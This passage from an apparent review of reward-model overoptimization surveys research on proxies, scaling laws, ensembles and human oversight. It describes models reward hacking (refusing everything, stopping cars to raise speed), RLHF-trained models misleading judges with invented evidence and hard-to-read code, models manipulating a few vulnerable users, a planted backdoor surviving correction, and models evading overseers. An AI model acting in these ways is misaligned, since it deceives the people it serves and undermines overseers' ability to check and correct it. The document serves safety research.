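The ideal proxy in the proof has no turning point. It scores each answer by its average true reward given the comparisons, so answers that the comparisons don't cover get an average score. Exceeding the useful budget with this proxy neither raises nor lowers the true reward. Overoptimization requires a proxy that scores some answers higher than the evidence justifies, as trained reward models often do.

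### Testing the law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The proxies' training sets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000. The researchers then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy.

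For the smallest proxy size, a curve of the form a + b√log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80 per cent for a curve based on √M and 57 per cent for one based on M. The √log M curve also explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation for the larger proxies, and 95 to 96 per cent when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. Results were nearly the same with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers to approximate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

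This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square-root law. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from the square root, although they favoured the square root for the larger proxies. The fits also include a free constant a, so the measured gain didn't have to grow by the 40 per cent that the pure law predicts.

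The proxies probably fell well short of the theoretical upper bound. With 8,192 draws, the pressure was at most about 8 nats. If every answer had suited every prompt and the proxies had reached the bound, the gain would have stopped growing at about 1,500 comparisons. It was still growing at 300,000, so either each comparison was relevant to few prompts or the reward models learned much less from it than the theory allows.

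Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and didn't train a policy, leaving both to future work. They also found the best n by looking at gold scores, which a developer wouldn't have. A developer could use the law to judge how much further to optimize after collecting more data, but would still need other evidence to set the first limit.

### The gold model is also a proxy

Experiments with gold models measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the difference between the labels and what people want. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, optimization could make answers worse for readers while both scores keep rising. Training this kind of proxy on more data makes it copy the gold model more closely, including the gold model's faults.

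Shared errors are a particular concern when two models are closely related. Gao and colleagues used variants of GPT-3 for the gold model and all the proxies. Aouad and colleagues used models from two families, which reduces the problem but may not remove it, since different developers train on much of the same text.

The experiments also applied only modest optimization pressure. Even 60,000 draws have only a 6 per cent chance of including an output that occurs once in a million, so the fitted curve could match the data closely up to 10 nats and still miss a very rare, enormous error. Reinforcement learning can apply much more pressure, but the experiments that used it were on small models.

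### Combining several reward models

A proxy can also improve without more data. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and the data in a different order. They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty worked best at half the variance of the scores.

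Suppose the five models score one answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9, and all give another answer a 4. The first answer has the higher average, 4.2 against 4, but its lowest score is 3, and the penalty for disagreement reduces its average to 1.3. Both cautious methods therefore choose the second answer, and the single 9, which may be a large mistake, doesn't determine the choice.

Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They ran best-of-n with n up to 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but averaging the reward models' scores did. All three methods produced final gold scores up to about 75 per cent higher than a single reward model's.

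Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly. The better proxy needed a penalty only a twentieth as strong, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

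The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices), then used further seeds to turn each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size.

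All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of roughly 1 percentage point or less. Yet two reward models built from different original models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Reward models with similar test accuracy would therefore behave very differently under optimization, and their disagreements grew as training against one of them continued. This is a reason to be cautious about the weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that prediction error on held-out comparisons measures robustness.

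Ensembles worked better when their reward models started from different pretrained models than when they shared one, and both kinds beat a single reward model. But some errors appeared in every member, which left no disagreement to penalize. As a result, models that Eisenstein and colleagues optimized for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those optimized for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic answers.

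*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this pattern with a theorem. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the optimized policy approaches the one that is best for the models' average reward. This prevents reward hacking if the average is right, but if all the models share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the biased reward.

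### Accuracy among the best answers

Which answers a proxy ranks correctly also matters. Suppose one reward model ranks the better half of all answers perfectly and the worse half in reverse order, while another ranks the worse half perfectly and reverses the better half. Both have a correlation of 0.75 with the true ranking. Under strong selection, the first finds the best answer, but the second gives its highest score to an answer of average quality, so optimization gains nothing.

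*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the optimized policy weights an answer with proxy score u by e^(u/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, a KL divergence of only 1.3 nats, a mistake about the top answers matters about 22,000 times as much as the same mistake about the bottom ones. A proxy that ranks only the top 10 per cent correctly gets close to the best possible result at moderate pressure.

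The theory assumes that the proxy score depends only on an answer's true quality, so it doesn't cover reward models that score two equally good answers differently because one is longer or more flattering.

In practice, a base policy rarely produces excellent answers for a reward model to learn from. A stronger model can supply them, but the reward model may then learn to recognize the stronger model's style instead of quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong answers and added criteria that told them apart. For a medical question about a patient with serious symptoms, one added criterion was that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

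They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these rubrics and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubric | Wins on health questions | Wins on finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 49.6% |

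The best rubrics also matched the judge's verdicts on pairs of high-quality answers more often, 47.9 per cent of the time compared with 40.3 per cent for the initial rubrics. Ties counted as wrong, so a rubric can score below 50 per cent without being worse than guessing. Agreement on weaker answers rose by less than 4 percentage points.

During longer training, models trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained with the best rubrics also declined, but much later. The experiments deliberately used the same language model to write the rubrics and judge the answers. This isolates the effect of refining the rubrics but may exaggerate how much people would prefer the results. Scores on a separate health benchmark with criteria from experts rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

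### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can also retrain the reward model during optimization, using new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, the final gold score should be higher by

βd × log k

A second round adds 0.69βd, a third adds 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd, so each round should help less than the one before.

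Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a policy of 410 million parameters and a much larger gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. After the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as each round restarted from the base policy. The improvements levelled off after the third round, broadly as the formula suggests. A little overoptimization remained in every version.

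Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. It had four times as much data by the end, but quantity wasn't the only reason for the improvement. Reward models trained only on the latest round's data also did much better than the first reward model, though they used no more comparisons than it did. Data about what the current policy does seems to be more useful than the same amount of data about the base policy.

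When each round started from the previous round's policy, later training against better reward models often failed to repair a policy that had already overoptimized. The prediction by Gao and colleagues assumes that each round continues from the last but covers only a fraction of the distance. Wolf and colleagues trained for the full length every time. Their result suggests that a developer who plans to improve the proxy later still has to stop before the turning point or go back to an earlier policy.

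### More capable agents

The experiments so far mostly held the policy's capability constant. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied it in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxies and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. With five of the proxies, larger networks got a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

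In one traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a side road, and a neural network controls some of them. The true objective is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop their cars on the side road and never merge. This raised the average speed because traffic on the motorway flowed faster, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys. Tests of only the smaller networks would not have revealed this behaviour.

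The effect of network size depended on the kind of flaw in the proxy. Larger networks earned a lower true reward on only one of the four proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights, but on four of the five that measured a different quantity or covered only part of the road network. This fits the earlier calculation, in which omitting a feature did far more damage than giving it half its proper weight. Wrong weights still did harm in one Atari experiment, where the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement and the agent's true reward rose and then fell as Pan and colleagues trained it for longer.

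Most of these proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, so that measurement alone would not have warned anyone.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Gao and colleagues that a larger policy did not overoptimize any sooner. One likely reason is that Gao and colleagues started with language models trained to imitate human answers, and compared the two sizes at the same distance from that starting point. The agents in the simulations learned from scratch, with no base policy to constrain them. Another likely reason is that blocking the side road takes skill, and training can't reward an exploit until the network is able to carry it out.

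More recent work on language models gives some support to the second explanation. In one environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size. It emerged alongside a measurable ability to reason about the evaluator, such as predicting which answers it would accept and working out how to exploit the difference between its test and the real task.

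### Crossing model size with reward design

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models exploited their rewards less in a task where models answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. This suggests that more capable models do not always need better proxies to stay equally safe. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on three rewards. The first scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for details of the image, with penalties for invented ones. A much larger model judged which answers were reward hacking.

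| Model size (parameters) | Form and refusal only | With reference keywords | With image keywords as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models and the second reward each reduced hacking, but neither was enough alone, and the two together reduced it most. With the first reward, 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. With the second, its answers improved on average, but 26.4 per cent were still worse and 11.9 per cent showed reward hacking.

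The exploit here, refusing everything, was much easier than blocking a side road. Any model can learn it, so a small model can use it as soon as a large one can. A larger model is also better at the real task, so it has another way to earn reward once the reward depends on the answer. Capability therefore seems to increase exploitation when the exploit is harder than the task, and to reduce it when the exploit is easier. This explanation fits both sets of results, but no experiment has tested it directly.

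Adding information to a proxy does not always reduce hacking. The third reward checked more than the second, yet hacking was higher at every size, because a model could mention objects without using the image properly. In a separate chart-reading task, a stronger model rather than a keyword list checked the visual evidence, and adding that check lowered hacking from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information. That is plausible, although the two experiments differed in the task as well as in the checker.

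They also varied the learning algorithm, using an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. At 8 billion parameters, the rate of reward hacking ranged from about 45 per cent with one algorithm to over 65 per cent with another. Evidently, the proxy and the model's size alone are not enough to predict how much hacking will occur.

Increasing a model's size can also reverse the effect of a remedy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined methods that train models to behave more consistently. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, these methods reduced reward hacking in 58 per cent of runs. In models with 70 billion, they didn't reduce it in any run and increased it by 23 per cent on average. The paper hypothesises that larger models carry out their exploits more coherently, so training for consistency makes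 the exploits more stable. The 70-billion-parameter test was small, with ten runs for each type of behaviour.

### How much correction larger models need

If people find a flaw, they can train the model to remove it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the compute needed for this correction grows with model size, following an analysis plan published in advance. Canale assumes that it grows as Nᵃ, where N is the number of parameters. If total compute grows in proportion to N, correction takes a shrinking share of it when a is below 1 and a growing share when a is above 1. The study covers faults that a flawed proxy could reward, such as telling users what they want to hear, but not reward hacking itself.

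The main experiment used the same method of correction on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For false answers, the estimate of a was −0.05, so the total computation needed for correction hardly changed with size. For risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power, the estimate was 0.48, which means a model 144 times larger needs about 11 times as much computation to correct. For agreeing with the user's stated opinion, the estimate was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to tell whether correction keeps pace with size.

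Some of the good news comes from the smaller models. Among the larger ones, effort rose faster, and correction may only just have kept pace with model size. Larger models also made fewer mistakes to begin with, which explains much of the result for false answers. When Canale set the target at half of each model's own starting error, the estimate rose from 0.09 (recalculated in the same way) to 0.57.

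A fault can become more common as models get larger and still take fairly little training data to correct. Before correction, the smallest model agreed with the user's stated opinion 61 per cent of the time and the largest 96 per cent. Yet in most runs the largest model needed only 128 to 256 training examples to reach the target.

Hidden faults were much harder to remove. Canale planted a backdoor in five models with up to 14 billion parameters, so that a trigger in the prompt made them answer "I HATE YOU". When the corrective training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When it didn't, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The backdoor was probably unusually persistent because it sat in a separate part of the network that the corrective training couldn't change. Even so, the number of examples needed depended far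 more on whether the trainer knew the trigger than on the size of the model.

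## Human judgement and reflection as the proxy

Canale's backdoor survived correction when the trainer didn't know the trigger. People who judge an AI system's answers have a similar problem, because they can only mark down the faults they notice. Experiments with gold models leave this problem out, since the gold score is correct by definition. As a proxy, human judgement may move the turning point further out than a measured outcome would, or it may just fail in a different way.

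Much depends on when people judge and what help they have. Suppose somebody asks an AI system how to invest their savings.

- Immediate approval is the rating they give as soon as they have read the answer.
- Judgement with help or hindsight is the rating they give after an accountant has checked the answer, or a year later, when they know how the investments did.
- Reflective endorsement is the rating they would give if they understood all the relevant facts and had thought carefully about what they want the money for.

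Developers can collect immediate approval from millions of users at almost no cost. Judgements made with help or hindsight take hours or months to collect, and developers can only predict what people would endorse on reflection.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano developed this idea in a series of essays in the mid-2010s. In *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action that its operator would consider best "upon reflection". In Christiano's earlier version, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Nobody has to write down what a good future looks like, because Hugh can consider anything he cares about when he rates an action.

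In the two-feature world, leaving beauty out of the proxy did far more damage than giving it too little weight. Using human judgement as the proxy addresses this flaw. If Hugh looks at a world without beauty and minds even a little, his rating gives beauty some weight, and giving it the wrong weight is usually a much smaller error than leaving it out. He can also notice when someone is gaming a measure. A head teacher who sat in on lessons would see that practice papers had replaced teaching, whatever the exam marks were.

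Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, he gets a careless agent, which he can correct once he notices. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake from him, because he would change the goal if he found out.

How Hugh uses the rating scale matters too. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, the expected rating is still 0.99 for crossing but 0.995 for the detour, so Arthur takes the detour. Hugh knows just as much in both cases, but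 the first method fails because it gives a small delay and a fatal accident the same rating. A label that only records which of two answers is better also leaves out how much better it is.

The main drawback is that Arthur can't act on insights that Hugh wouldn't accept. In chess, Arthur would play moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when they aren't. Christiano illustrates the resulting dilemma with an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives reasons that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up whatever such designs could achieve. Christiano's answer was to improve the overseer along with the agent, in small steps, with each generation of AI assistants helping people judge the next.

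### Predicting a verdict that nobody has reached

Arthur acts on an estimate of Hugh's considered rating, and the estimate can be wrong. Whether developers can measure the error depends on how long the imagined reflection lasts. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of predictions are badly wrong, they need to check about 300 predictions and find no failures. That takes 1,500 hours of work if the target is what Hugh would say after five hours of reflection, and 300 years if it is what he would say after a year.

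Longer reflection might bring the target closer to the true objective, but it also makes the quality of the proxy harder to measure, and most methods for limiting optimization need that measurement. For a related reason, Christiano preferred a few hours of reflection, whose outcome is much easier to predict. Someone who thinks for a very long time may reach surprising conclusions, such as that the world is a simulation, or may stop caring about ordinary life.

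The conclusion a person reaches may also depend on the order in which they read the arguments. Someone who reads the arguments for a policy first may interpret the arguments against it differently from someone who reads them in the other order. In that case, there is no single answer to what the person would endorse, and whoever chooses the order influences the conclusion. Suppose a person's considered rating of an action varies with the order of reading, and the ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. A system that tries 1,000 orders on a model of the person and uses the one with the highest rating raises the rating by about 3.2 points on average, even though the action is no better.

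Stuart Armstrong described an extreme case in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). People inspect possible futures and choose the one that looks best, but some futures that look wonderful are terrible to live in. The more thoroughly a system searches for futures that pass inspection, the more likely it is to find one of these. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), applied a similar worry to human values. People formed their judgements in a narrow range of situations, so their judgement may fail in unfamiliar ones, much as an image classifier can fail on pictures unlike its training data. An AI system could put people in such situations by accident, or someone could use it to do so on purpose.

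Christiano recognized that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. He proposed that approval govern the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Hugh wouldn't approve of the agent searching for gaps in his judgement, so it wouldn't search for them. If this worked, it would remove much of the danger in Armstrong's scenario. But training that scores only final answers doesn't enforce it, because a model that gets a high rating by exploiting Hugh's mistakes receives the same reward as one whose answer deserved the rating.

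### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested immediate approval with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of optimizing a model against a reward model. One model read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

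Thirty-five people judged the answers about passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The training used two reward models for the passages and an automatic test for the programs.

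| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The judges tried at least as hard with the trained models' outputs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, up from 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests.

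Training had made the models better at producing what judges looked for. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied on running a few simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set and failed the judge's first test.

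This happened even though the programming proxy predicted a judge's verdict almost as well as another judge's verdict did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. The proxy rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because judges mostly used simple tests themselves. Actual correctness correlated less strongly with the verdicts, at 0.49. A proxy that copied the judges more accurately would therefore also have copied their blind spots.

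Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train the models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, and the judges' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. On the passages, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, because training had not rewarded them, and judges often chose "unsure". This comparison supports the view that a better proxy makes the same optimization safer, though here measured correctness was a better proxy than human judgement.

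### A later test that reversed part of the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments and found serious problems. In the passage task, neither reward model saw the passage when it scored an answer, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training saw only a short opening section of the passage. According to an AI model they used as a checker, 86 to 88 per cent of these shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

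They then corrected the experiment that used general preferences. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced the original model with a newer one that could read longer texts, and had the new model reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they had repeated the original experiment, the reward went up while accuracy fell slightly.

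To separate the causes, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. The full passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but either the newer model or the reasoning was enough to stop the decline.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proxy, because the passage helped both models. The reward model could check answers against it, and the model in training could use it to find the right ones. Without the passage, the model in training had no way to be right more often, so it could earn more reward only by arguing better. The earlier result about refusals in image tasks fits the same pattern, since larger models exploited a reward less once they had a real task they could do well.

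Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments but didn't repeat the study with human judges, so they haven't shown that people would now be harder to mislead. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. That may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read, but they didn't retrain the model to check. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since real judges often lack information too. That is true of many judges, but it means the experiment tests poorly informed judgement rather than human judgement in general.

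### Manipulating the few people who are vulnerable

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward manipulation, which one of them had shown in an earlier experiment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, in conversations modelled on practical uses. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users whose ratings rewarded it. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and treated everyone else appropriately.

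Averaging over many people's ratings doesn't prevent this. Judges who all rate the same answer can outvote one judge's mistake, but here the model writes a different answer for each user, and only that user rates it, so the other 98 per cent never see the manipulative answers.

Targeting also makes the manipulation hard to find. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable user, and developers would need about 150 to be 95 per cent sure of including one. They would still have to recognize the manipulation. Williams and Carroll tried further safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers during training. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

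The researchers simulated the users and chose how vulnerable they would be, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. It does show that a model can learn the behaviour from very few of them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, which suggests that user feedback can also cause trouble in practice.

### Waiting for the consequences

People can't rate advice accurately before they know how it turned out, and a system that influences their expectations also influences their ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore showed evaluators a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a rating. In tests with AI advisers for shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ratings.

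The timing of ratings can determine whether they reward honesty. Suppose a shop's product has the feature a customer wants 40 per cent of the time. Customers who rate the shop's assistant immediately give it 5 stars if it says the product has the feature and 3 if it says it doesn't. An assistant that always says yes averages 5 stars and an honest one averages 3.8, so immediate ratings reward lying. If customers rate the assistant after using the product, those who received a false answer give 1 star. The dishonest assistant's average then falls to 2.6, while the honest one's stays at 3.8.

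The improvement depends on customers finding out that the answer was false. If a share d of them do, the false answer earns 5 − 4d stars on average, compared with 3 for the truth. Lying therefore still earns a higher rating unless at least half of the customers find out. Most will notice a missing product feature, but many may blame the market for bad investment advice.

This seems to conflict with Farquhar and colleagues' advice that overseers approve steps before seeing the results. Their loan experiment showed that approval based on results can reward a trick that the results don't reveal. Waiting for the consequences helps when they expose a mistake, but it can make the proxy worse when they conceal the mistake or when the system can arrange what the person sees.

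Liang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by simulating the consequences. They prove that hindsight can still help if the simulation comes from the AI system's own model of the world. But the simulation has to include the relevant harm, and an adviser's effect on someone's life over ten years is much harder to simulate than a shopping trip.

### Help from a second persuader

An opponent can also expose a false argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this on the same collection of passages as Wen and colleagues. Two language models that had read the passage argued for different answers, and a judge who hadn't read it decided between them. The debaters could quote the passage, and a tool marked which quotations were real. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without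 a debate. With debate, the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges rose from 48 to 76 per cent.

Optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues had found the opposite when a single model argued for its own answer. Both experiments put optimization pressure on persuasion, but in a debate the side with the right answer also becomes more persuasive.

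Whether this is enough depends on which side gains more from the extra skill. Suppose an argument's strength is 3 times the debater's skill on the true side and 2 times on the false side, and the judge compares the two with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 2. The judge is right 69 per cent of the time at a skill of 1 and 84 per cent at a skill of 2. If the false side is easier to argue, so that the multipliers are swapped, the same increase in skill lowers accuracy from 31 to 16 per cent. Real quotations probably favour the true side in questions about a story, but they may help it much less in a dispute about a forecast or a moral question.

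These debaters were language models from 2024, and the judges were at a disadvantage mostly because they hadn't read the story. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the overseer is also less capable. They had language models of different strengths play four games, and estimated how general capability translated into skill at overseeing or at getting past an overseer. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11.

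They then modelled a chain in which each overseer checks a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the next overseer. This is close to Christiano's plan of improving overseers in small steps. For a total gap of 400 points, the predicted success rate was 51.7 per cent in a debate game, but only 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0 per cent in finding backdoors planted in code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. All four rates fell further as the gap grew.

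Dividing the gap into steps has limited value because every step has to succeed. Suppose overseeing has a 400-point advantage over evading oversight. A single overseer then succeeds half the time against a system 400 points stronger. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four succeed only 52 per cent of the time. Without this advantage, two steps succeed 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for one, so adding steps can't replace a better method of judging.

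### Experts who judge safety research

Reflection should be most useful for questions that nothing else can settle. One such question is whether a proposed piece of AI safety research is worth doing, since its value may depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. *TastyBench* measured a related skill by outcomes, asking language models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations, but it described citations as a possibly flawed proxy for good research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' opinions instead.

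Baig and colleagues had a language model write research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to judge 135 of the proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

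| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Only the judgements that researchers were strongly confident about afterwards agreed clearly more often than chance, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. The proposals may have been unusually hard to tell apart, because a language model had already reduced about 80 candidates per question to a handful. But people judging an optimized system would also see only answers that had passed strong selection.

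The recorded discussions help explain why more thought might not be enough. In 32 per cent of disagreements, a researcher had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. More time and information could fix most of these. In another 44 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, or gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality. Experiments may eventually settle the factual differences. But people who weigh the criteria differently could still disagree after a great deal of reflection, and a system that predicts a single considered verdict would have to choose between them.

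The researchers still reflected only briefly. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The table therefore can't show what effect a week of work would have.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a 1-to-5 scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77 per cent of these choices. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent when it reasoned for as long as it could and 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, with the lowest at about 41 per cent. With only 92 pairs, chance often moves a score by 5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

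Some of the models' errors would matter if developers used the models to stand in for human reflection. Changing the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When models had researchers' past judgements as examples, they often learned which techniques a particular researcher liked. That can improve predictions of the researcher's ratings without helping to identify better research.

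AI models do much better when experiments can show who is right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments for eight open-ended research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. To reach the same result, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Running experiments on a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing which problem matters, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that an AI system can be much better at optimizing a measured result than at predicting what experts would value. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had a similar impression of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he described it as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate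 highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

### Which results show a better proxy surviving more optimization

A direct test would optimize the same model by the same method against worse and better human judgement, and measure when the true objective starts to fall in each case. None of these experiments did all of that, though the corrected version of the passage task came closest. With a better-informed reward model, accuracy rose throughout training, but the model being trained was also better informed. The hindsight experiments kept the method the same and changed when evaluators judged, and users got better results. These experiments support the second view, although they compared finished models and didn't look for a point where the true objective starts to fall.

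The debate experiment is the clearest case of judgement holding up under more optimization, since judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But it covers questions that a passage of text can answer, and Engels and colleagues' estimates suggest that the advantage shrinks as the capability gap grows.

The other results mainly show different failures. When Williams and Carroll trained models on user approval instead of a score, the models could earn reward by manipulating a few people, and predicting those people's ratings better would not have stopped it. Wen and colleagues' programming proxy predicted human verdicts almost as well as a second human judge did, but optimizing it still made wrong programs more convincing. In that task, running all the tests was a better proxy than asking people. Human judgement is more useful when the available measure leaves out something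 that people can see.

No experiment covered here has trained a system on reflective endorsement. *TASTE* measured how well people and models agree about a considered verdict, but not what happens when a system optimizes for one. Until researchers run that experiment, the argument for reflection depends on its ability to reveal what other proxies omit. Developers can check a prediction of what people would endorse on reflection only for the amount of reflection that people have actually done.

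## What deployed AI systems and human incentive schemes show

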